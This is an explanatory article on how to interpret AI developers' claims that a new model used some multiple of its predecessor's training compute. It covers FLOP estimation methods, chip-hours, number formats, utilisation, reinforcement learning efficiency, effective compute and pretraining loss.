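# How to read AI developers' claims that a model used "ten times the compute" of its predecessor

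## What does "ten times the previous model" claim, and why do outsiders rely on it?

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic done to train an AI model. More of it tends to produce a more capable model, so researchers use it to compare models and track the field's growth. Developers of the leading models seldom publish the figure. They are more willing to share compute multiples, which are statements that a new model used some number of times the compute of an earlier one. Outsiders base much of what they believe about the size of recent training runs on these statements.

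Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, wrote on X about Grok 3 that "Pretraining is now complete with 10X more compute than Grok 2" (quoted in Shilov, *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*). When OpenAI (2025) launched o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the company wrote of "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, spoke more loosely when he defended the industry's slow progress towards bigger runs, writing on X that building new data centres "to actually 100x gpt-4 compute takes time" (quoted in Transformer, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*).

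None of the three claims has a unit. Musk's is the most complete because he names a stage of training (pretraining) and an earlier model (Grok 2), but he could have been counting arithmetic operations, hours of chip time, or operations adjusted to give some credit for better methods. OpenAI's sentence has no baseline either, though o1 is the likely one, since the next sentence compares o3 with o1, its predecessor. The passage is under a heading about reinforcement learning, and it is unclear whether "training compute" there means that stage or all of training. Pandey names GPT-4 but no stage, and he may not have meant a single training run, since a new data centre raises the compute a company owns regardless of how the company uses it.

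### How to calculate training compute

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. Here "FLOPs" means a number of operations, which is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the operations per second that measure a chip's speed. Shilov's headline changed Musk's "compute" to "compute power", which strictly speaking is a speed.

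Training compute totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. According to Epoch AI, training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and at that pace a tenfold increase takes about 19 months. A developer who claims "10x" over a model from a year and a half ago is therefore describing roughly the field's average growth rate.

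Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Everything after that is post-training. The part of post-training that uses the most compute is now often reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it according to how well it did. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes RL in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as the second stage of training, which teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

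Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines training compute as the operations needed to train the final version of a system. That leaves out the experiments and abandoned runs that came before. There are two standard ways to work it out, which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set side by side in 2022. One counts the operations from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

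Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. For each token, the model makes a prediction using about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more, for a total of six. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any given token, in which case only those count. If the model trains on the data more than once, each pass counts. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25, operations.

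The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical for large runs and works through the example of ImageGPT, an early OpenAI image model. OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100, which peaks at 125 trillion operations per second. An assumed utilisation of 30% gives 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10^21 operations. Where both methods are possible, Epoch AI prefers to count operations, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation.

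### Why outsiders fall back on multiples

Both formulas need facts that developers withhold. When OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in 2026, it did not disclose their parameter count, architecture, training data or methods. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, a newsletter issue, described this as the company's "usual practice".

A list that Epoch AI compiled in 2025 illustrates what analysts do instead. It covers 33 models that Epoch AI believes took at least 10^25 operations to train. For several, such as Llama 3.1-405B, the parameter count and the amount of data were available, so Epoch AI could calculate the total with the first formula. The list cites a total announced by the developer for only one model, Inflection AI's Inflection-2. It gives no figure for eight of the 33 models.

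For many of the others, Epoch AI estimated compute from test scores, asking how much a model of known size would have needed to do as well. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-v2 was more than four times the true figure. The method also doesn't work for reasoning models such as o1 and o3, which do better on tests partly because they spend more compute while answering, so Epoch AI declined to apply it to them. OpenAI's "additional order of magnitude" is therefore almost the only first-hand evidence outsiders have of o3's scale.

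Analysts can also use a multiple to estimate a missing number directly, though they may override the result if it conflicts with evidence they trust more. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5, the successor to Inflection-2, used "40% of the compute of GPT-4". Forty per cent of 2.1 × 10^25, the figure for GPT-4, is 8.4 × 10^24. Epoch AI instead listed Inflection-2.5 at 1.0 × 10^25, the same as Inflection-2, because the newer model did better across a range of tests and Epoch AI thought it unlikely to have used less compute.

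Companies have reasons to prefer a ratio to a total in FLOP. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) published the company's internal measurements of how well its models predict text. He acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that shared safety measures justified it. The same worry presumably applies to a total in FLOP, which a rival could use to estimate what a training run cost and how efficient its methods were. A total may also matter to regulators, since the EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. With a ratio, a company can show investors and customters that it is growing while revealing very little to anyone who doesn't already know how much compute the previous model used.

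A more mundane explanation for the missing units is that a ratio doesn't grammatically need them, so "10x" looks complete where "4 × 10^26" without a unit would look like a misprint.

### What each form of claim is worth

The best source is a technical report that gives parameters and tokens, or chips and time. Readers who have these figures don't need the multiple, though they can use it as a check. For example, Pangu Ultra's developers published both a comparison with other models' compute and the figures needed to calculate the compute of their own model, which is also on Epoch AI's list. Such reports come mostly from developers who release their models for anyone to download, so they are scarcest for the models people most want to know about.

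A launch post, like OpenAI's for o3, is a considered company statement, and a multiple in it probably reflects something the company measured. But it is written to present a product. OpenAI's sentence is part of an argument that more RL keeps making models better, and readers can follow that argument knowing only that compute went up a lot, without knowing what OpenAI was counting.

Developers often plot a model's scores against training compute and leave the numbers off the compute axis, as OpenAI did for o3. If the axis is logarithmic and the spacing of its tick marks is clear, a reader can measure the ratio between two models with a ruler, often more precisely than a written claim would give it. But the reader may still not know what kind of compute the ratio measures, and a designer may have drawn the slide for looks rather than accuracy.

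Fewer people review remarks made in a livestream, which is how xAI presented Grok 4. Speakers round numbers, improvise, and switch mid-sentence from discussing one stage of training to another. Even in writing, "an order of magnitude" is imprecise, because on a logarithmic scale anything from about 3 to about 30 rounds to ten.

Social media posts vary more than any other form because so much depends on who is writing. Musk runs xAI and could know the figure exactly, but he was promoting a model that was about to come out, in a post with no room for definitions. Pandey had left OpenAI and was making a point about patience, so his "100x" shouldn't be read as a measurement. A short post from the right person can still settle what a formal document left vague. Anthropic stated in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 operations, and a post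 on X made clear that this included RL, as LessWrong user backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

News stories about such posts add their own inferences. Shilov reported that Grok 3 trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which Musk's post does not mention. Shilov inferred this from the timing and says so in the text, but the headline does not separate the inference from the quotation.

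Leaks can be more informative than anything official, since nobody has removed details for publication. According to Transformer, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second in the usual 16-bit format. Over 95 days, that many chips could perform 6.4 × 10^25 operations at full speed, or between 1.9 and 3.2 × 10^25 at typical utilisation. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 falls within that range. However, OpenAI has never confirmed the inputs. Epoch AI cites GPT-4 as an example of its "speculative" grade, which allows for an error of up to 31-fold in either direction, but its list of large models gives the same estimate the milder label "low-precision".

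Whatever form the claim takes, it helps to ask whether the speaker would want the number to look high or low. xAI was advertising scale, whereas Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) advertises efficiency. The start-up, which has far fewer chips than the large developers, says it matched the base version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer operations. The "10x" in the paper's title refers to a saving in compute, relative to a baseline that Magic describes only as "leading open-weight base models". A reader who skimmed both companies' announcements could easily take the two tenfold figures for the same sort of claim.

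### Four things to establish

Readers need to know what unit a multiple is in before they can base an estimate on it. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that an H100 is about three times as good as the older A100. A developer who switched from A100s to H100s and used ten times the chip-hours would therefore have performed roughly thirty times the operations. If the developer was instead counting effective compute, which includes gains from better training methods, the number of operations would have risen less than tenfold.

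The meaning of the multiple also depends on which training stages it covers. Suppose RL made up 5% of the older model's training compute (an invented share). Using ten times as much compute for RL and the same amount for pretraining would raise the total by 45%, while using ten times as much for every stage would raise it by 900%.

The baseline can be unclear even when the claim names it. "GPT-4" might mean the original model or a later one with GPT-4 in its name, and Epoch AI's estimates range from 2.1 × 10^25 for the first GPT-4 to 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o.

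Finally, readers can convert a ratio into an amount of compute only if they have an anchor, a model whose compute is published or well estimated. The baseline is often not that model, because the developer never disclosed its compute either. Even a decent estimate may be too imprecise to use, because Epoch AI's middle grade, "likely", allows for a tenfold error in each direction, as large as the step that a "10x" claim describes. The baseline for Grok 3 is Grok 2, whose compute xAI has not published. Epoch AI bases its estimate for Grok 2, 3.0 × 10^25, on training time, the available hardware and public statements by xAI and Musk, so the multiple and the number it multiplies come partly from the same source.

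## What is being counted: operations, chip-hours, chips or money?

Consider two imaginary training runs on Nvidia's H100 chips. Run A uses 10,000 chips for 100 days, calculates in a 16-bit number format, BF16, and achieves 40% utilisation. Run B uses 50,000 chips for the same 100 days, calculates in an 8-bit format, FP8, and achieves 35%. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit formats and twice that in 8-bit ones, according to Epoch AI. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the two totals are:

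run A = 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 8.64 million = 3.5 × 10^25 operations

run B = 50,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 million = 3.0 × 10^26 operations

The table also includes a rental cost at $2.74 per chip-hour, what H100s rented for in mid-October 2026 according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Unit | Run A | Run B | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
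| Chips | 10,000 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Chip-hours | 24 million | 120 million | 5 |
| Rental cost | $66 million | $329 million | 5 |
| Operations | 3.5 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 8.75 |

The developer could truthfully say that run B used five times the compute of run A, counting chip-hours, or nearly nine times, counting operations. The change of format doubles the peak speed, but utilisation is an eighth lower, so run B performed 5 × 2 × 0.875 = 8.75 times as many operations. With the same changes in format and utilisation, a developer could announce "10x" after using less than six times the chip-hours.

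### Number formats

The BF16 number format stores each number in 16 bits, and FP8 uses 8. FP8 numbers are less precise, but a chip can move and multiply them about twice as fast. A count of operations doesn't reflect this difference. Epoch AI makes no adjustment for format in its database, and the formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives the same total for any format.

If training in FP8 works nearly as well as training in BF16, run B's model got almost nine times as much training, and the operation count is the better guide to its likely abilities. But 8.75 is 75% too high as a measure of how much hardware the developer committed.

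Real runs gain less than a factor of two from FP8, because utilisation falls. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, reported utilisation of about 54% in BF16 and 43% in FP8 for Llama 3 405B on up to 2,304 H100s, which means FP8 gave 1.6 times as many operations per hour. For the 70-billion-parameter version on about 2,000 chips, the gain was only 1.3. Run B's gain of 1.75 is therefore somewhat high. Analysts also disagree about the peak. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the FP8 peak of the H800, a version of the H100 made for China, at only 1.5 times its BF16 peak. With their figures, run B would be 6.7 times run A.

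This can have a larger effect on newer chips. The H100 has no fast 4-bit format, but its successors do, and Nvidia lists the speeds of its GB200 systems in FP4, FP8 and BF16 in the ratio 4:2:1. A developer who moved from BF16 to FP4 could in principle report four times the operations from the same chips in the same time. The ratio of FP4 to FP8 speed may be growing. Sun's personal website lists it at about three for more recent Nvidia racks, but this is a weak source, and its FP4 speeds are for running finished models, not training them.

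Converting chip time into operations also requires the right peak speed from the specification sheet. Chip makers' headline speeds typically assume structured sparsity, in which the chip skips half the multiplications because the model has zeros in a fixed pattern. The ordinary "dense" speed is about half as high, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Nvidia's BF16 figure for a rack of 72 GB200 chips works out to 5 × 10^15 operations per second per chip, which *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) halves to 2.5 × 10^15 before calculating utilisation.

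They then divide by this BF16 peak even when the run uses FP4, so their "utilisation" can exceed 100%. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) also divides by the BF16 peak for 8-bit runs, and warns that the resulting percentages are not utilisation of the FP8 peak. A reader who multiplied one of those percentages by the FP8 peak would get twice the true number of operations.

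### Utilisation

Software alone can change how many operations a chip performs in an hour. In Patel and Nishball's benchmarks of a GPT-3-sized model on 128 H100s, BF16 utilisation rose from 34% to 54% during 2024 as Nvidia improved its code. The same number of chip-hours therefore provided 57% more training at the end of the year than at the start.

Run A's 40% is close to the 41% Meta achieved when it pretrained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s. Some recent runs have achieved much less. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the start-up Reflection, gives 21% for steady pretraining, or 18% if the average includes the slow period after each restart. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a much smaller model, also gives an average of about 21%. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining, below Epoch AI's usual 30–50%, because the H800s in their sample have slower memory and slower links between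 chips.

Beam is a good test of converting chip-hours to operations because Reflection published enough to also calculate the operations from the model's size and training data. Pretraining used 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 21.9 days. At a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 BF16 operations per second per chip and 18% utilisation, that gives 4.7 × 10^24 operations. The model uses 23.4 billion parameters per token and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so counting six operations per parameter per token gives only 3.3 × 10^24.

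Lost time accounts for most of the 40% discrepancy. The run recovered from failures 103 times, and Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went on steps that contributed to the final model. Multiplying by 0.77 lowers the hardware estimate to 3.6 × 10^24, within 9% of the other method's result. Few developers publish that percentage, so an outsider who knows only the chips, the dates and a typical utilisation will tend to overestimate the compute.

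### Why RL does fewer operations per chip-hour

In RL, the model first generates answers one token at a time. For each token, the chip fetches all the model's parameters from memory and does very little arithmetic with each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model on an A100. The parameters take up 140 billion bytes, and generating one token takes 140 billion operations, or one operation per byte fetched. The chip can do 156 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so it runs at 0.6% of its peak speed and spends the rest of the time waiting for data.

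Generating many answers at once helps because one fetch of the model's weights serves all of them. With 64 answers, the ceiling on chip utilization rises to 64/156, or 41%. But the chip must also reread each answer's stored context at every step, and the batch shrinks as shorter answers finish, as *CTRL* (2026) explains. Pretraining avoids the problem because the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together.

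Generating tokens takes a much larger share of the time than of the operations. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts about 2 operations per parameter to generate a token and 6 to learn from it, so generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. Yet *NgramRL* (2026) reports that generation can take more than 70% of the time. If the same chips do both jobs, these figures imply that they run about seven times more slowly while generating. Chips that reached 35% utilisation while learning would reach 5% while generating, and 14% overall.

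That is within the 5–20% that Denain and Wu assume for RL in the body of their article, though their appendix gives 1–10%. EngGPT2's developers report that utilisation stayed "well below 10%" in post-training, which for them includes fine-tuning.

The choice of range matters a great deal. If a developer spends equal chip-hours on pretraining and RL, the midpoints of Denain and Wu's main ranges imply that RL did half as many operations as pretraining. The appendix's range implies about a fifth. (xAI's claim of equal spending on the two stages for Grok 4 runs into this problem.)

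Number formats add to the uncertainty, since developers often generate responses in one format and update the model in another. Nvidia reported that the RL stage of its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model took 140,000 H100-hours, with generation in FP8 and learning in BF16. Epoch AI estimated 1.5 × 10^23 operations from this, assuming the 16-bit peak and 30% utilisation. Using the 8-bit peak would double that, while the 16-bit peak with 5% utilisation would give 2.5 × 10^22. The highest and lowest of these estimates differ twelvefold, although all three use the same number of chip-hours.

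Newer hardware has probably narrowed the gap between RL and pretraining. Prices in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* imply that a GB200 chip processes about 11 times as many tokens per hour as an H100 when each user receives 54 tokens per second. Its BF16 peak is only 2.5 times as high, according to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, so it uses its arithmetic units more than four times as efficiently on this task. The improvement is likely to be smaller for RL, because the GB200's advantage grows as users demand faster replies. RL has no users waiting for replies, so developers can run the large, slow batches that suit an H100 better. Software is also helping. CTRL's developers run generation and learning on the same chip at the same time, so that learning can use the arithmetic units that generation leaves idle.

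No direct measurement is available from a large RL run on the new chips. Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for roughly four weeks of RL, with four to five chips generating text for every one updating the model, but did not publish utilisation for that stage. If all the chips ran throughout, RL took 2.2 times the chip-hours of pretraining. At 5–20% utilisation, those chip-hours could amount to 0.9 to 3.4 times the operations used in pretraining.

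### Money

The cost multiple in the table is 5 only because the table uses the same price per chip-hour for both runs. Denain and Wu allow for $1.50 to $3.00. If run A's price were $3.00 and run B's were $1.50, run B would cost 2.5 times as much as run A. If the prices were reversed, it would cost ten times as much. Prices can differ even within one week. In mid-October 2026, the median advertised price for an H100 was $3.53 per hour, while customers were paying $2.74.

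The multiples differ more when the developer also changes chips. Suppose the developer followed run A with a run on 20,000 GB200 chips for 100 days, still in BF16 and at 40% utilisation. The new run would use twice as many chips and chip-hours as run A, but five times as many operations. The cost multiple depends on whether the developer rents or owns its chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200, a chip of the same generation, at $9.52 an hour in late November. At that price, the new run would cost about seven times as much as run A did at $2.74. SemiAnalysis estimates that a large cloud company that owns its chips pays $1.86 an hour for a GB200 and $1.17 for an H100. At those rates, the new run would cost 3.2 times as much as run A.

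A company's total spending on compute is an even poorer guide, because most of it goes on experiments and other research. A company could increase that spending tenfold without training any single model on ten times the compute. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for about 10% of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 23% and 12%.

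### Parameters, data and cluster size

Some multiples that sound like compute count parameters or training tokens instead. Beam has more parameters than Llama 3.1-405B (501 billion to 405 billion) and was pretrained on about one and a half times as many tokens, but its pretraining took less than a tenth of the operations because it uses only 23.4 billion of its parameters on each token. Even when a model uses all its parameters, ten times the parameters means ten times the compute only if the amount of data stays the same. With ten times the data as well, it means a hundred times the compute.

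The size of a cluster can mislead in the same way. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on a third fewer chips than OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4, but Meta's chips were H100s instead of A100s and performed nearly twice as many operations in total, going by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A company may also use only part of a cluster for a run. Reflection kept 8 of the 72 chips in each rack out of its main training jobs as spares, and used them for less urgent work until they were needed.

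## When does the multiple mean effective compute?

Operations, chip-hours and dollars all measure what a developer put into a training run. Effective compute measures the result, in a roundabout way: it is the amount of compute that an older method would have needed to produce an equally good model. If a new method reaches the old method's performance with 1/f of the compute, then

effective compute = f × raw compute

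where raw compute is the number of operations the chips actually performed. A developer who doubles raw compute and also finds a method twice as efficient has quadrupled effective compute.

Developers rarely explain how they arrive at f. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses at the calculation and illustrates it with made-up numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 operations and better methods in 2026. Its scaling curve for the 2025 methods, which relates performance to compute, implies that matching the new model with those methods would have taken 10^26 operations. The 2026 methods are therefore 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3, times as efficient.

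This company could truthfully announce "3x the compute" or "10x the compute". An outsider who read "10x" as a multiple of raw operations would estimate that the new model used 10^26 operations, more than three times the actual number.

### Why f changes with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that each new method has a fixed f for converting between effective and raw compute. It defines the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new method needs C/f(C) operations to match what the old one achieves with C.

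A little algebra shows when f stays constant. Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, tends to fall with compute along a power law. Suppose the two methods follow these curves, where E is a floor that neither can get below:

old method: loss = E + a × C^(−α)

new method: loss = E + b × C^(−β)

Setting the losses equal and solving for the gain gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

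If α and β are equal, the exponent of C is zero and f is constant. If the new method's loss falls more steeply, β is larger than α and f grows with C.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for both patterns by training small models. In one set of experiments, they changed a single component at a time, such as the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters), and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the savings appeared not to depend on scale. The savings also overlapped, so multiplying the individual factors predicted a total improvement of 21.7 times over an older design, while the measured total was 7.9 times. A developer who calculates f by multiplying the savings from separate experiments could easily exaggerate it.

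The older design was the LSTM, a network common in language models before the Transformer, which today's models use. Here f did grow with scale. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as efficient at 2.5 above the floor, which takes more compute to reach. Gundlach and colleagues put the advantage at about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017. They calculate that a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data also became more valuable with scale. Extrapolating to 2023, they account for a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM, and attribute 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the Transformer and this change in dividing compute.

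The extrapolation is long. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, about 14,000 times fewer than Llama 3.1-405B, so a small error in a fitted exponent becomes a large error in f. But the problem doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If a developer keeps training the same Transformer design on more compute and measures effective compute in LSTM terms, f rises from 7.9 to 29 between the two losses above. The effective multiple is then 3.7 times the raw one, even though the developer has invented nothing. If the developer measured against an earlier Transformer instead, the two multiples would be equal. An effective multiple therefore needs a reference method as well as a reference model, and developers hardly ever name the method.

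Suppose the company in Davidson's example also ran its 2026 methods on only 10^25 operations, and found that the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to do as well. At that scale, f would be 2.5 instead of 3.3. Someone who knew only the smaller test and divided "10x effective" by 2.5 would conclude that raw compute had risen fourfold, when it had tripled.

### How fast efficiency improves

Outsiders who want to convert an effective multiple usually have to use an average rate of efficiency growth, and published rates differ. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in an earlier study that the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 was 22,000-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for bias in the historical data might cut that total by a factor of ten, which would leave a rate of about twofold a year.

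Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran experiments instead of analysing historical models. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models with different combinations of the two, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. However, their largest runs used 10^19 operations, about one two-millionth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and they could use only public methods and data. If gains grow with scale, the leading developers have probably done better.

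The highest published rate here is about sixfold a year, from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They start from capability, using 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models. Few models have taken all the same tests, so the researchers fitted a formula that places models and benchmarks on one scale:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. The fit uses no information about dates or compute, so Ho and colleagues could estimate efficiency growth from the resulting capabilities without assuming a growth rate in advance.

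Their rate of sixfold a year is probably higher partly because benchmark scores include the benefits of post-training. A model trained to reason through RL scores higher even if its pretraining was no more efficient. Counting these gains is reasonable, but it makes the rate a poor guide to pretraining alone.

The estimate is also uncertain because calculating a rate of efficiency growth requires the models' training compute, which the leading developers mostly keep secret. And one number can't describe a model completely. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, so a Claude model's effective compute would depend on the tests used. I would treat sixfold as a plausible central figure for overall capability, with an error of at least a factor of two either way.

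Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year inside the companies, which he suspects come from calculations like the one in his example. For each of these rates, the table below gives the raw multiple that a developer's claim of "10x effective compute" over an earlier model would imply.

| Efficiency growth per year | Models 6 months apart | 1 year apart | 2 years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 7.1 | 5 | 2.5 |
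| 2.5-fold | 6.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 6-fold | 4.1 | 1.7 | 0.28 |
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 1 | 0.1 |

If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model with "10x effective" compute trained one year after its predecessor used 10/6, or about 1.7 times, the raw compute. With a two-year gap, the newer model would have used about a quarter of the older one's operations.

A tenfold increase is also less impressive in effective compute than in raw compute. Raw compute grows 4.4-fold a year on average. If efficiency grows sixfold a year as well, effective compute grows about 26-fold a year, and a developer keeping pace would reach "10x" in eight and a half months, compared with 19 months for raw compute.

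### Where developers have used the effective sense

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to testing a model for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. The policy defined effective compute as roughly the compute that training would have taken without any improvement in technique. A revision in October 2024 replaced the fourfold rule with a check on whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one to go through full testing. One criterion kept the factor of four but applied it to performance on automated tests in risky domains. Another criterion was six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques.

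There is good reason to base safety rules on effective compute. If better methods alone increase it sixfold a year, they would produce a fourfold increase in about nine months, which a count of operations would not include. For the same reason, "4x" in these policies is not evidence that Anthropic's training runs were growing by that factor.

OpenAI's best-known example is less clear. In September 2024 Tadao Nagasaki, the head of OpenAI's Japanese business, showed a slide at a conference that placed a model called "GPT Next" far above GPT-4, and he spoke of a hundredfold advance. Online accounts explained the factor as effective compute, including gains from better architecture and more efficient learning. That reading is plausible, but it seems to have come from people reporting on the talk, not from a formal OpenAI statement. The company told the news site Mashable that "GPT Next" was a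 placeholder and that the graph was illustrative.

The two readings give very different estimates of the next model's compute. A raw hundredfold increase on GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 operations is 2.1 × 10^27. If the hundredfold was in effective compute, and the new model was due at the end of 2024, 21 months after GPT-4, efficiency growth of 2.5-fold to sixfold a year would reduce the raw multiple to between 4 and 20. The new model would then use between about 9 × 10^25 and 4.2 × 10^26 operations.

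### Testing a claim with pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is one way to check an effective multiple, at least for pretraining. Researchers give a model text it has not trained on and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

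A developer with a scaling curve for its old method can turn two losses into an effective multiple. Rearranging the power law gives

effective multiple = ((old loss − E) / (new loss − E))^(1/α)

where E and α belong to the old method. Dividing the answer by the ratio of raw operations gives the gain in efficiency. If a company claimed "10x effective compute" and published its losses and the old curve, outsiders could check the claim in a minute.

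So far, outsiders have only the models' losses. In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, which was at about 0.99. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 was at about 0.91, and Pachocki wrote that a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The chart's horizontal axis shows dates, but Raschka would have preferred the number of operations.

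Without the curve, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 is consistent with very different effective multiples. For example, if α is 0.1 (an invented value), the multiple is (0.99/0.76)^10, or about 14, with a floor of zero, and (0.49/0.26)^10, or about 565, with a floor of 0.5.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the same series for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156, seven times as fast.

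A sevenfold change in slope implies much more than a sevenfold change in compute growth. Loss falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, so on a single scaling curve, making loss fall seven times as fast means raising the yearly growth factor to the seventh power. If OpenAI's effective pretraining compute had grown 1.5-fold a year before the break, it would have had to grow about 18-fold a year afterwards. If it had grown 4.4-fold a year, the average for raw compute alone, the later rate would be around 37,000-fold, which is absurd. So either OpenAI's effective pretraining compute grew very slowly for three years, or the series doesn't track it properly.

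There is some support for slow growth. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied those improvements together and then used computing capacity that had accumulated in the meantime. gw offers this as the default explanation that others need to beat, not as an established fact. It fits the arithmetic well, since delayed scaling would produce a flat stretch followed by a burst.

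But the series could also be misleading. Zvi Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 5% fewer tokens (an invented figure), each token carries more information, and an equally good model's loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.96. That rise is as large as the improvement from more than two years of progress at the earlier rate. If OpenAI didn't correct for such a change, the flat stretch would look flatter than it was. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

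The choice of test text matters too. OpenAI's test set comes from its own codebase, so a model trained on more code would probably score better on it without being better at predicting other text. Patel and Han avoided loss because they were comparing models trained on different data, and a fixed test text would have favoured whichever dataset resembled it most.

Even a perfect measurement of pretraining loss would miss post-training. Kaplan points out that the measure doesn't depend on RL at all. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the two models are 0.74 units apart, which is well over a year of progress for the leading models. The effective compute multiple between them would be close to 1 if calculated from loss, but large if calculated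 from benchmarks.

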